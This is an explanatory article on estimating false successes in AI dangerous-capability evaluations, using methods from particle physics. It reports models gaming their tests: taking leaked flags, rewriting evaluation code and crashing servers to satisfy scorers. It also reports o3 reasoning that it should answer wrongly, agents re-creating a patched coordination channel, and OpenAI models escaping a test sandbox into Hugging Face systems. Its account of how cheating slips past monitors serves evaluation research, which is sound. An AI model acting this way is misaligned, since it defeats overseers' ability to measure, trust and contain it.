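# Inferring rare dangerous capabilities from AI evaluations when part of the background is simulated

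## What background means in an AI evaluation, and why some of it is simulated

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. Dangerous-capability evaluations test for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a pathogen. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), an introduction from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), focuses on what a model can enable a particular actor, or the model itself, to accomplish. It defines a capability as dangerous if the capability weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm, so an impressive skill is not necessarily dangerous.

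An evaluation for a rare dangerous capability sometimes yields a few successes among many failures. A model can pass a hacking test because it can hack, because someone had posted the answer online, or because the grading program made a mistake. Anyone who wants to claim that the model has the capability, or to dismiss that claim, needs to estimate how many passes would have occurred without it. Particle physicists call this number the background and have long estimated it partly from measurements and partly from computer simulation. AI testers worry about the sources of such passes, which they call contamination, reward hacking and grading errors. The practice of adding up the passes expected from each source comes from physics.

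### Runs and scorers

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", in which a model must carry out a 32-step attack. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to do this. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the objective is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, and the 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones for scoring. The model works through a scaffold, the set of tools, prompts and feedback loops that lets it issue commands, read the results and continue. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

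A run is one such attempt, in which the model gets its instructions, works until it stops or uses up its budget, and receives a verdict from a scorer. In AISI's evaluation software, Inspect, every evaluation combines a set of tasks, a procedure by which the model produces an answer, and a scorer that judges the answer. According to *Scorers*, part of Inspect's documentation, some scorers extract a specific answer and check it, some measure how close a text is to the right answer, and some have another model judge the answer. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes automatic grading as "often by an LLM", a large language model.

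A recorded success is a run that the scorer marks as showing the capability, rightly or wrongly. Wrong marks matter because a pass or fail result doesn't show how the model got it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which agents passed in unintended ways. Some found the answers to hacking challenges in online blogs, and others rewrote the evaluation code so that it reported success whatever they had done.

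### Two meanings of "rare"

People call a capability rare when a model shows it in few attempts, and also when no earlier model had it. The Mythos Preview result was rare only in the second sense, because 3 in 10 is not a low rate. It is no longer rare in that sense either. In May 2026 AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it in 3 of 10.

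A capability can have a low success rate per attempt even if many models share it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied behaviours that a small test may never show but that can appear once a model answers billions of requests. They worked with the probability that a given request produces the behaviour, which varies between requests. So a rate of 1 in 100 might mean that every attempt has a 1% chance of success, or that the model succeeds nearly every time on one kind of task in a hundred. This difference matters outside the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) found that forecasts of this sort can be far too low if the test set lacks a rare kind of input that occurs in real use.

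The two meanings also raise different concerns about background. No model gets through 32 dependent steps by luck, so the doubts about a first completion concern shortcuts in the network and faults in the scoring. When a model appears to succeed once in a hundred attempts, a grader that wrongly passes even one failure in 200 can account for half of those successes. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) also points out that a single success may establish that something is feasible without showing much about a typical attempt.

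### Signal and background in an invented example

In an invented example, a model has to break into a simulated company network and read a protected file. The scorer records a success if the file's contents appear in the model's final answer. The evaluators make 1,000 target runs, which are runs of the model under test on tasks where the capability would show, and the scorer records 12 successes.

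Signal means the recorded successes that the claimed capability produced, here those where the model really broke in. Background means the recorded successes that occurred without that capability. The 12 recorded successes are a mixture of the two, and the proportions can't be determined from the count alone.

To estimate the background, the evaluators make 3,000 control runs, in which the capability cannot cause a recorded success. Suppose they close every security hole in the network, so that no intrusion can work, and change nothing else. The scorer still records 12 successes, which must have come from leaked answers, lucky guesses, tampering with the scorer or grading mistakes. If these happen at the same rate in both sets of runs, the evaluators should expect 4 background successes in their 1,000 target runs. The transfer factor, here one third, is the number that converts the control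 count into this expectation. Subtracting the 4 expected background successes from the 12 successes recorded in the target runs leaves an estimated signal of 8.

Physicists call this arrangement the on/off problem. In *Evaluation of three methods for calculating statistical significance*, Cousins, Linnemann and Tucker use the example of a gamma-ray telescope. Astronomers point the telescope at a possible source and count photons, then point it at an empty patch of sky nearby and count again. If they watch the empty patch three times as long, they divide its count by three.

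The calculation depends mostly on the condition "at the same rate", and there are reasons to doubt that condition even in this simple case. A model may search harder for ways to cheat when it cannot complete a task honestly. According to a timeline of 2026 events at OpenAI relayed by CSIS, models in training that were accidentally given impossible tasks used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat. If closing the holes doubled the rate of cheating and of every other false success, the correct transfer factor would be one sixth and the expected background would be 2.

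What counts as background also depends on the claim. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, as summarised by CSIS, the models obtained information there that helped them cheat. A pass obtained with stolen answers is background for the claim that the model can solve the test, but the theft is about as strong a signal as possible that it can break into a company's network.

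### p-values, Z-values and likelihood ratios

Some background is always possible, so an evaluator needs to measure how badly a count fits the hypothesis that background alone produced it. A smaller invented example illustrates the three usual measures. In it, the background averages exactly 1 recorded success per batch of runs, these successes occur independently, and one batch yields 3 successes.

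The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is only background. Counts of independent rare events follow the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly *n* events with a mean of *m* is e^(−m) m^n / n!. The chance of 3 or more events with a mean of 1 is therefore 1 − e^(−1)(1 + 1 + 1/2), or about 0.08. The calculation assumes that there is only background, so 0.08 is how often a count this high would then occur, not the probability that there is only background.

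The Z-value expresses the p-value in standard deviations of a bell curve. A p-value of 0.08 corresponds to a Z-value of about 1.4. Cousins and colleagues give a p-value of 0.00135, or about 1 in 740, for a Z-value of 3.

A likelihood ratio compares how probable a result is under two hypotheses. Suppose one hypothesis is that there is only background, and the other is that the model also has the capability, which adds 2 successes per batch on average, for a mean of 3. The probability of exactly 3 successes is 0.061 with background alone and 0.224 with the capability, so the result is about 3.7 times as probable if the model has the capability. Calculating this ratio requires specifying how much signal the capability would produce. A p-value doesn't require this, so it is easier to calculate but less informative.

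The same arithmetic is not quite enough for the larger example, because the figure of 4 was estimated from only 12 control successes.

### Two things called simulated

The company network in the example is a simulated environment, an imitation with machines that respond to the model's commands and files it can steal. The background can also be simulated, but here "simulated" means calculated. Someone specifies how often each capability-free route leads to a recorded success, and a computer works out how many such successes to expect. In the invented example, the assumptions might be that one task in 200 has its answer somewhere online, that the model finds and uses that answer half the time, and that the scorer wrongly passes 3 in every 2,000 failed runs. A program that repeatedly simulates 1,000 runs under these assumptions will average about 2.5 successes from leaked answers and 1.5 from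 grading errors, or roughly 4 in total.

An evaluation can have a simulated environment without a simulated background, or the reverse. An evaluation in a simulated network may take its whole background from control runs. Kapoor and colleagues, by contrast, had an agent build a simple app and publish it in Apple's real App Store. That test had little or no simulated environment, but one could still calculate how often such a test would seem to succeed for the wrong reasons.

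Confusing the two leads to errors because faults in the environment can change the count. Suppose that whoever built the target networks left a copy of the protected file in a folder open to everyone, but whoever prepared the control networks removed it. If 5 target runs in 1,000 end with the model picking up that copy, the true background is 9, but the evaluators still believe it is 4. More control runs without the copy will only make them more confident in that figure. This is a systematic uncertainty, an error that comes from a wrong assumption and does not shrink with more runs of the same kind, unlike statistical uncertainty, which comes from limited counts.

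Faults can also have the opposite effect. Kirgis and colleagues cite benchmarks in which tool-use errors account for more than half of failed tasks, and a run that breaks down halfway produces neither signal nor background. What an environment leaves out also affects what a result means. AISI's networks contain no active defenders, and models are not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. A completed attack there is signal for AISI's claim, which was about small, weakly defended systems. The same run may not be evidence for a claim about well-defended systems, since the attack could have succeeded only because nobody was watching.

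### Why simulation is hard to avoid

Evaluators simulate the environment because they cannot stage real attacks on real companies. CSIS adds that evaluators cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises in safe tests, and should not try to after the recent containment failures.

Evaluators simulate part of the background mainly because they have no ideal control. That would be a copy of the model that lacked the capability in question but was otherwise identical, so everything the scorer passed when the copy ran the same tasks would be background. The available substitutes all differ from the target runs in some unwanted way. An older model may be unable to break into the network, but it is probably also worse at finding leaked answers and fooling the scorer, so its count will tend to understate the background. Closing the security holes keeps the model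 the same but changes the task. When evaluators use simulation, it is usually to calculate the transfer factor, which accounts for how such differences affect the count.

The other reason for simulating background is that control data are scarce. In the invented example, 3,000 control runs gave 12 successes. The usual rough error on a count is its square root, here about 3.5, so dividing both by three gives an expected background of 4, give or take 1.2. Halving that error would take 12,000 control runs. If each run is an expensive attack that lasts hours, calculating the background instead looks attractive.

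### The Higgs boson search

The discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 is a well-documented case of a rare signal on a partly simulated background. The Standard Model of particle physics predicted the particle, and physicists looked for it in proton collisions at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. A Higgs boson decays almost at once, sometimes into four leptons (electrons or muons), and the detector registers only the decay products. Other known processes also produce four leptons.

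*Observation of a New Particle* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2012) reports 13 four-lepton events near the new particle's mass. About 4.9 were expected from background, and about 5.3 more from a Higgs boson of the predicted kind. The invented example of 12 against 4 is on this scale. The discovery required combining the four-lepton events with the particle's other decays, which brought the excess to 5.9 standard deviations. The probability that background alone would fluctuate at least that far is 1.7 in a billion.

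About half of the 4.9 came from simulation together with a theoretical calculation of the rate. Massimi and Bhimji describe the procedure in *Computer simulations and experiments* (2015), a philosophical study of the discovery. One program generates collisions according to theory, and a second calculates how the detector would respond to the particles. The software that analyses real data then analyses the simulated signals, so that the errors it would make on real tracks should also occur on simulated ones. The equivalent in AI testing would be to run simulated answers through the actual scorer, so that the results include the scorer's mistakes.

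The other half came from processes that are harder to calculate, and the physicists estimated it using control data. They relaxed some of their selection rules and, for one group of events, required that at least one muon fail a test that good candidates pass. This gave samples rich in background and nearly free of Higgs bosons. They measured the background in these samples, then used transfer factors taken from simulation to estimate the background in the region of interest. Massimi and Bhimji call the result a "hybrid of simulated and experimental data".

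Physicists sometimes estimated the background from real data even when they could have simulated it. The Higgs boson also decays into two photons, and for that decay ATLAS had about 59,000 candidate events, enough to fit a smooth curve to the data on both sides of the bump and estimate the background beneath it. They used simulation only as a check. The same method could have been used for the four-lepton decay, as Massimi and Bhimji note, but with so few events many different curves would have fitted, and simulation gave the smaller uncertainty. Philosophers still disagree about how far a simulation can be trusted in this role.

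The physicists could predict how often the background processes occur by using a theory that decades of experiments had tested. AI evaluators who borrow the method have no comparable theory for predicting how often a language model will come across a leaked answer.

### Where AI testing differs

Evaluators can check each success individually, which gives them one advantage over ATLAS. A pair of ordinary Z bosons can leave the same four leptons as a Higgs boson, so ATLAS could estimate that about five of its 13 events were background but could not tell which five. An evaluator with 12 recorded successes can read all 12 logs to see what the model did. If a log shows the model copying the file from an open folder, that success is background and the evaluator can exclude it.

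Evaluators who read the logs still need to estimate the background. An answer that the model memorised in training may look in the log like a good idea. Logs can also be enormous. Kapoor and colleagues mention transcripts of hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and say that no pass through them is certain to catch everything of note. Reading only the target runs also makes the comparison with control runs unfair. If an evaluator reads 12 target successes and removes 5, the remaining 7 should not be compared with the 4 expected from unread control runs, because reading those runs might have lowered the 4 as well.

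The Poisson formula suits AI evaluations less well than physics experiments because runs can depend on each other. The formula assumes that one success does not make another more likely, which is a good approximation for separate proton collisions, but runs of an AI model often share tasks. If all 12 recorded successes in the invented example came from repeated runs on a single task with a leaked answer, they would be closer to one event than to twelve. Runs can also communicate. In the events CSIS describes, OpenAI patched the weakness its agents had used to coordinate, and the agents set up the channel again within days.

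Finally, the system under test may detect that its environment is simulated and act differently. Kirgis and colleagues quote a log in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalized for doing too well on physics questions and so should answer incorrectly. If a model does this in the target runs, some of the signal is missing and the count is too low, however good the background estimate is.

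## Stating the claim and listing the other explanations

The evaluators in the invented example have 12 recorded successes in 1,000 target runs and expect 4 of them to be background. Before testing whether the excess is real, they have to decide what to claim, because the same 12 successes can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another.

### Four claims that need different evidence

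The weakest claim is that the model can break into such a network at all. One genuine intrusion establishes it, however many other runs fail. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats this as the separate question of whether a model can produce an output under any elicitation procedure. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out what a model can do.

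A claim about how often the model succeeds needs the number of successes, the number of runs and an estimate of the background. The invented example has 12 recorded successes in 1,000 runs and an expected background of 4, so the estimated signal is 8, or 0.8%. The statistical error on the 8 is about 3.7, which combines the errors on the 12 and the 4. The rate could therefore easily be 0.5% or 1.1%.

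The choice of denominator also matters. Kaur describes Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. A reader can therefore calculate the rate per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%, but not the rate per response, which matters more to users. Kaur also points out that a different elicitation procedure or scoring rule changes the rate even when the model stays the same.

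To claim that the model succeeds more often than an earlier one, testers need a success rate for each model, each with its own background. Suppose, still in the invented example, that an earlier model had 7 recorded successes in 1,000 target runs, and that its own control runs gave an expected background of 3. Its estimated signal is 4, half the new model's 8. But the difference between the two signals has a statistical error of about 4.6, which is larger than the difference. Kaur's figures show that comparing two models takes much more data than detecting a behavior once. If a model produces harmful output on 1% of prompts, a test of 299 prompts has a 95% chance of catching it at least once. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a second model has halved the rate, testers need about 3,679 prompts for each model.

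Finally, someone may claim that the model crosses a set threshold. If the threshold is a 1% success rate, the evaluators can't say which side the model falls on, even if they have proved that it can break in. A rough measurement would be enough if the threshold were far from the estimate. Developers may also state a threshold in words, such as the full automation of AI research, and then someone has to argue from a test score that the model does or doesn't fit that description.

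### Where background comes from

A model is most likely to succeed by chance when a task has few possible answers. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, offers four options per question, so random guessing scores 25%. Lucky guesses fall on tasks at random and seldom recur when the evaluators repeat the run, and the log contains an answer with no work leading up to it. Redesigning tasks to have many more possible answers removes nearly all lucky guesses. In a capture-the-flag challenge, for example, the model has to hack into a system to find a secret string, the flag. If the flag is 16 random hexadecimal characters, a guess has about one chance in 18 billion billion of being right. In late 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a search of its own evaluation logs for cheating. All 14 models whose attempts it examined on Cybench, a public set of such challenges,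 had tried to guess the flag on at least one of 40 tasks, and none ever guessed right.

A model may instead have seen the answer in training. It then tends to submit the flag early, after little investigation, and it does better on old public tasks than on equally hard private ones. A model that repeats a mistake in the published answer key has probably seen the key. New, private tasks prevent memorisation. Changing the flag in an old task takes less work, but the model may still remember the method. Whether a remembered method counts as background depends on the claim, since human hackers also reuse published techniques.

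Models can also look up the answer during the test. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench challenge with a flag or walkthrough from the internet, and one in which o3 did. Cutting off internet access prevents this, but some tasks require it. CAISI left access open on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software, so that models could install the programs they needed. In 2 of 498 tasks, o3 used that access to read a later version of the code in which the bug was already fixed.

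Exploiting the scorer means satisfying the automatic check without doing the task. On CVE-Bench, where a model has to attack a server through a known security flaw, one task counted as solved when the server stopped responding, and GPT-4o sent the server random data until it went down. Such successes cluster in a few tasks because several models find the same loophole there. Designers can close a loophole once they know of it, and some defences cover a whole class. For example, SWE-bench Verified restores the original test files before grading, so the models that rewrote those files gained nothing. But a more capable model may find more of the loopholes that designers haven't thought of.

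A scorer can mistakenly pass a run in which the model honestly failed, without the model doing anything to cause the error. Evaluators can find these errors by having a person or a second scorer grade the same run again and looking for disagreements. Checking for an exact flag removes most of them, but an AI judge that reads free text will always make some, so evaluators have to correct for its error rate. Grading errors can also lower the count of successes. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions are faulty, and a wrong answer key usually lowers a capable model's score.

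A simulated environment can contain shortcuts that its builders did not intend. CAISI found that models had taken a Cybench flag from a configuration file, where someone had left it by accident. In the data, a shortcut looks like a run that reaches the goal without the steps that should lead there. Builders can remove each shortcut they find, but a larger network has more places where one can go unnoticed. They may also want to keep some, because real networks have stray passwords too. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) deliberately puts default passwords and an earlier intruder's malware in its ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks), and a model that uses them is doing the exercise as intended.

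Human help can come from hints in the instructions, answers to the model's questions, or a tester restarting a run that has got stuck. Testers can usually find this help in the log, as long as the log records everything they did. They can prevent it by fixing the instructions in advance and leaving the model alone, or they can include the help in the claim. AISI included it in the claim for its network ranges, where the model starts with access to the network and explicit instructions to attack it.

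Attempts to cheat are much more common than successful cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, found that every model it tested for this behaviour tried to cheat in some hacking tests. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of them, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Only successful cheating adds to the background, so using 14.1% as the background rate would greatly overstate it. AISI also saw no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and attributes the differences largely to training. An evaluator therefore can't safely use one model's cheating rate for another.

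### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do and got three different answers depending on how it counted cheating. The highest was more than 20 times the lowest.

METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR measures length by how long a skilled person would need. To estimate the horizon, it needs some tasks that the model can do and some longer ones that it can't, so that the horizon lies between them.

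METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests, and in another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

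| How METR counts a run with detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | not given |

Each way of counting a cheating run makes an assumption about what the model would have done if it had not cheated. Counting the run as a failure assumes that the model would have failed, which may be too harsh. Even so, the resulting estimate of 11.3 hours isn't a safe lower limit, because any cheating that METR missed pushes it up. Counting the run as a success treats background as signal. Dropping such runs left METR with no data on several long tasks that would have been especially informative, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

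METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, because the result depends too heavily on which cheating METR detected and how it treated those cases. The 270-hour figure is also far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure, since only 5 of the 228 would take a person 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR adds that the cheating rate itself can depend on the prompts and the exact wording of a task.

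Each interval in the table covers only the statistical uncertainty within one way of counting. The first has an upper limit of 40 hours, well below the other two estimates. More runs would narrow each interval but would not make the three estimates agree, because the disagreement is systematic.

How cheating is scored also determines how GPT-5.6 Sol compares with other models. Lee gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview if cheating counts as failure. The model is far ahead of Opus 4.6 when cheating is counted as success.

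METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. This argument is reasonable when the threshold is far off, but a trend is poor evidence about a model that might depart from it, and the benchmark scores could contain the same kind of background. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

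METR has since added tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by *MIT Technology Review*. Longer tasks make long horizons easier to measure, but METR would still have to decide how to count a run that cheats.

### When one success is enough

A time horizon depends on many runs, so a few dozen doubtful ones can make it unreliable, but the claim that a model can do something at all needs only one success that background cannot plausibly explain. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the testing procedure would report such a success by mistake.

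Suppose the evaluators see a success, repeat it, and check it. Let *e* be the probability that this whole procedure would lead them to report a success if the model lacked the capability, and let *s* be the same probability if the model had it. The likelihood ratio is *s*/*e*. Since *s* is at most 1, the ratio is at most 1/*e*. Kaur gives the ratio as 1/*e*, which assumes that a capable model would certainly succeed.

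If *e* is 0.0001, the ratio is at most 10,000. Someone who initially gave the model a 1% chance of having the capability (odds of 1 to 99) could then raise that to about 99% (odds of about 100 to 1). Few evaluations, even large ones, produce evidence that strong.

It is hard to know *e*. Repeating the run reduces *e* only if the causes of false successes vary from run to run. A scorer that wrongly passes one failure in 200 at random will pass two failures in a row only once in 40,000 times. But if the scorer always passes a particular wrong answer and the model repeats that answer, the second success adds no evidence. A leaked file causes the same problem because it will still be there the next day. To rule out these causes, evaluators have to change the setup, for example by using a different scorer or a freshly built network with a new flag.

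Evaluators are also never certain of their estimate of *e*. Suppose they are 90% confident that it is 0.0001, but see a 10% chance that they have overlooked something and that it is really 0.1. The probability of a false success is then the average of the two, weighted by confidence:

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01009

The likelihood ratio is therefore at most about 100, not 10,000. The person who started at 1% would end at about 50% rather than 99%. Averaging the ratios would give about 9,000, which is wrong because the likelihood ratio compares the overall probabilities of the result, and the overall probability of a false success is 0.01.

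Nearly all of that 0.01 comes from the possibility of an oversight. Even if the evaluators reduced 0.0001 to zero, the ratio would stay at 100. If an independent check of the set-up cut the chance of an oversight from 10% to 1%, the ratio would rise to about 900. So once *e* looks small, looking for mistakes in the set-up is more useful than repeating the same test.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made the same argument about calculations of catastrophic risk. A report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion has really given the probability if its argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* is the soundness of the argument, then

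P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed, and one in a thousand that the catastrophe happens if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. "Probing the Improbable" applies this reasoning to the claim that the Large Hadron Collider could not endanger the Earth.

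They considered the objection that doubt about an argument could lower the probability as easily as raise it. They replied that when an estimate is already extremely low, nearly any other value is higher. The same applies to *e*. They also gave reasons to think that flaws are common. One study they cite estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all were examined as closely as those in the leading journals, and audits of spreadsheets in real use found error rates of about 88%. Nobody has comparable figures for AI evaluations, so the 10% in the example is only an illustration. But even experienced testers make such oversights, as CAISI's stray flag shows.

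### The 32-step network range

Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, which chance can hardly explain. If a model had a 50% chance of getting through each of the attack's 32 steps by luck, it would complete the attack about once in 4 billion attempts. Even with an 80% chance at each step, it would succeed about once in 1,260 attempts.

Arithmetic cannot rule out cheating in the same way, because a single shortcut might bypass many steps. To check for cheating, AISI manually reviews transcripts for all the capability evaluations it publishes. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in its reported results.

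The evidence is good enough to support the claim that Mythos Preview can complete this attack, but it is weaker for the other kinds of claim. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65% (exact 95% interval). The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed none of its 10 attempts. If the two models were equally good and 3 of the 20 attempts succeeded, all 3 successes would be Mythos Preview's about 10% of the time.

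The average number of steps completed adds some evidence. AISI reported 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6. Much of that lead comes from Mythos Preview's three full runs, which account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps. Its other seven runs averaged about 18. Excluding a model's best runs understates its performance, but it shows how much the lead depends on a few attempts. The later version of Mythos Preview provides stronger evidence because it completed 6 of 10 attempts. If it were no better than Opus 4.6, there would be only about a 1 in 200 chance that all 6 completions came from it.

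Being better than Opus 4.6 doesn't put Mythos Preview far ahead of all other models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions sceptics who point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's expert-level challenges and Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%.

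With chance ruled out, the main doubt is about what the range leaves out. It lacks active defenders, penalties for setting off alarms, and defensive software that real companies often have. The model also starts with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. These omissions limit how far anyone can extend AISI's claim about weakly defended systems, and more completions on the same range would not change this.

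They also make the range less useful as models improve. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an AI attacker beat two scenarios when nobody defended them, one of which was a simulated technology company with about 20 machines. AISI expects undefended ranges to stop distinguishing between the best models, and plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. None of the posts AISI had listed by late November 2026 announced results from such ranges.

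Failures on a range can have other explanations too. In April 2026, Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, because it got stuck in the office network that comes before the industrial machinery. The failure is therefore weak evidence about its ability to attack the machinery. The later version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

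### Reading the transcripts

Reading a run's transcript, or log, is often enough to classify it. One of CAISI's transcripts shows GPT-5 downloading a walkthrough of a Cybench challenge, searching it for the letters that mark a flag, and submitting the string it found, so that run can be classified as background without statistics. Reading transcripts can also uncover capability that the scores missed. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a case study of 6,390 transcripts, found refusals and faulty tools, either of which can make a capable model fail.

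Evaluators need software to help them review so many transcripts. CAISI gave language models a list of the known ways to cheat on each benchmark and had them score the transcripts. People then confirmed every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. AISI used a similar monitor and compared its results with cases that people had already identified. Both institutes warn that their tools may miss cases, and AISI describes its counts as lower bounds. Any successful cheat that both the tools and the readers miss is still counted as apparent signal.

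Asking the model does not solve the problem. When AISI asked models about their cheating, less than half of the answers described it as wrong, and they often stated that the rules allowed it. Some of these answers may have been right, because METR and AISI both define cheating partly by what a task forbids, and two careful readers can disagree about the same run if the instructions are vague.

The reasoning a model writes while working is more useful, but incomplete. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. AISI found that models often cheated without writing anything about it. Claude Opus 4.7, which varies how much reasoning it produces, rarely wrote any for the action in question.

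An omission from the log can be ambiguous in other ways. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, another testing organisation, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. The model may have recognised tests less often, or it may have recognised them without writing that down. Similarly, a memorised answer can be mistaken for a good idea that the model came up with itself.

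As a result, it is easier to prove from a transcript that a success was background than that it was signal. For hacking tasks, evaluators can partly address this by replaying the recorded commands against a fresh copy of the network. This shows whether the attack works, but not whether the model figured it out for itself.

In the invented example, suppose the evaluators read all 12 successful target runs and find 7 clear intrusions, 3 clear cases of background and 2 that they can't classify. The claim that the model can break in depends only on the 7 clear intrusions. Because of the 2 unclassified runs, the success rate in this sample is between 0.7% and 0.9%. The number of background successes is between 3 and 5, which is consistent with the 4 expected from the control runs.

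Suppose instead that they find 12 apparent intrusions and no background. If the expected background is 4, the chance of seeing none is only about 2%. Either the estimate of 4 is too high, perhaps because the model cheats more when the security holes are closed, or some of the 12 had a cause that the log doesn't record.

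## Estimating the background from control runs, simulation and past trends

In the invented example, the expected background of 4 comes from 12 recorded successes in 3,000 control runs. It is right only if false successes are as common per run in the control runs as in the target runs. Evaluators can measure the expected background in control runs that closely match the target runs, calculate it entirely by simulation, or measure it in less similar control runs and use simulation to correct for the differences.

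### Measuring, simulating, or both

To measure the background, evaluators count the false successes in control runs that use the same model, scaffold and scorer as the target runs, then divide that count by the number of control runs per target run. They don't need to know why false successes occur, but the rate per run must be the same in both sets, and the control runs must produce enough false successes to give a usable count. This is the best procedure when runs are cheap and the control differs from the target in only one small respect.

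A simulated background depends on the rate assumed for each route to a false success. In the invented example, leaked answers contributed 2.5 of the 4 expected false successes. If the model found and used a leaked answer 80% of the time instead of 50%, leaked answers would contribute 4 and the total would be 5.5. The simulation omits any route that nobody thought of, however common it is. Simulation makes sense when no available control is close enough and evaluators can measure each rate separately, for example by checking a sample of the scorer's verdicts by hand.

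The third procedure takes only a ratio from the simulation. Suppose a simulation predicts 15 false successes in the 3,000 control runs and 5 in the 1,000 target runs, but the control runs give 12. The simulated control count is a quarter too high, but the ratio of 15 to 5 may still be right. Dividing the 12 observed false successes by 3 gives an expected background of 4 in the target runs, instead of the 5 predicted by simulation alone. An error that inflates both predictions by the same factor cancels out, but an error in only one of them does not. This procedure suits cases where control runs are plentiful but differ from the target runs in ways the evaluators understand. ATLAS used it for about half of its four-lepton background. AI testers already make control measurements, but using a simulated ratio to convert them into an expected background is a method from physics.

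### The ratio tau

Cousins and colleagues use the Greek letter tau for this ratio:

τ = expected background in the control runs / expected background in the target runs

The expected background in the target runs is the control count divided by τ, so the transfer factor is 1/τ. In the invented example τ is 3, because there are three times as many control runs and the background is equally frequent in both. If background were twice as frequent per target run as per control run, τ would be 1.5. The counts are the same in every row of this table, with 12 recorded successes in the control runs and 12 in the target runs:

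| Background per target run, compared with a control run | τ | Expected background | Estimated signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as frequent | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Equally frequent | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Twice as frequent | 1.5 | 8 | 4 |
| Three times as frequent | 1 | 12 | 0 |

More control runs would not show which row is right, because they measure only the background in control runs.

The ratio also depends on how often the model genuinely succeeds, because a run that ends in a real intrusion can't also end in a false success. This hardly matters when only 8 runs in 1,000 end in real intrusions. But if a stronger model broke in on 60% of target runs, only the other 40% could produce background. With everything else equal, τ would rise to 7.5 and the expected background would fall to 1.6.

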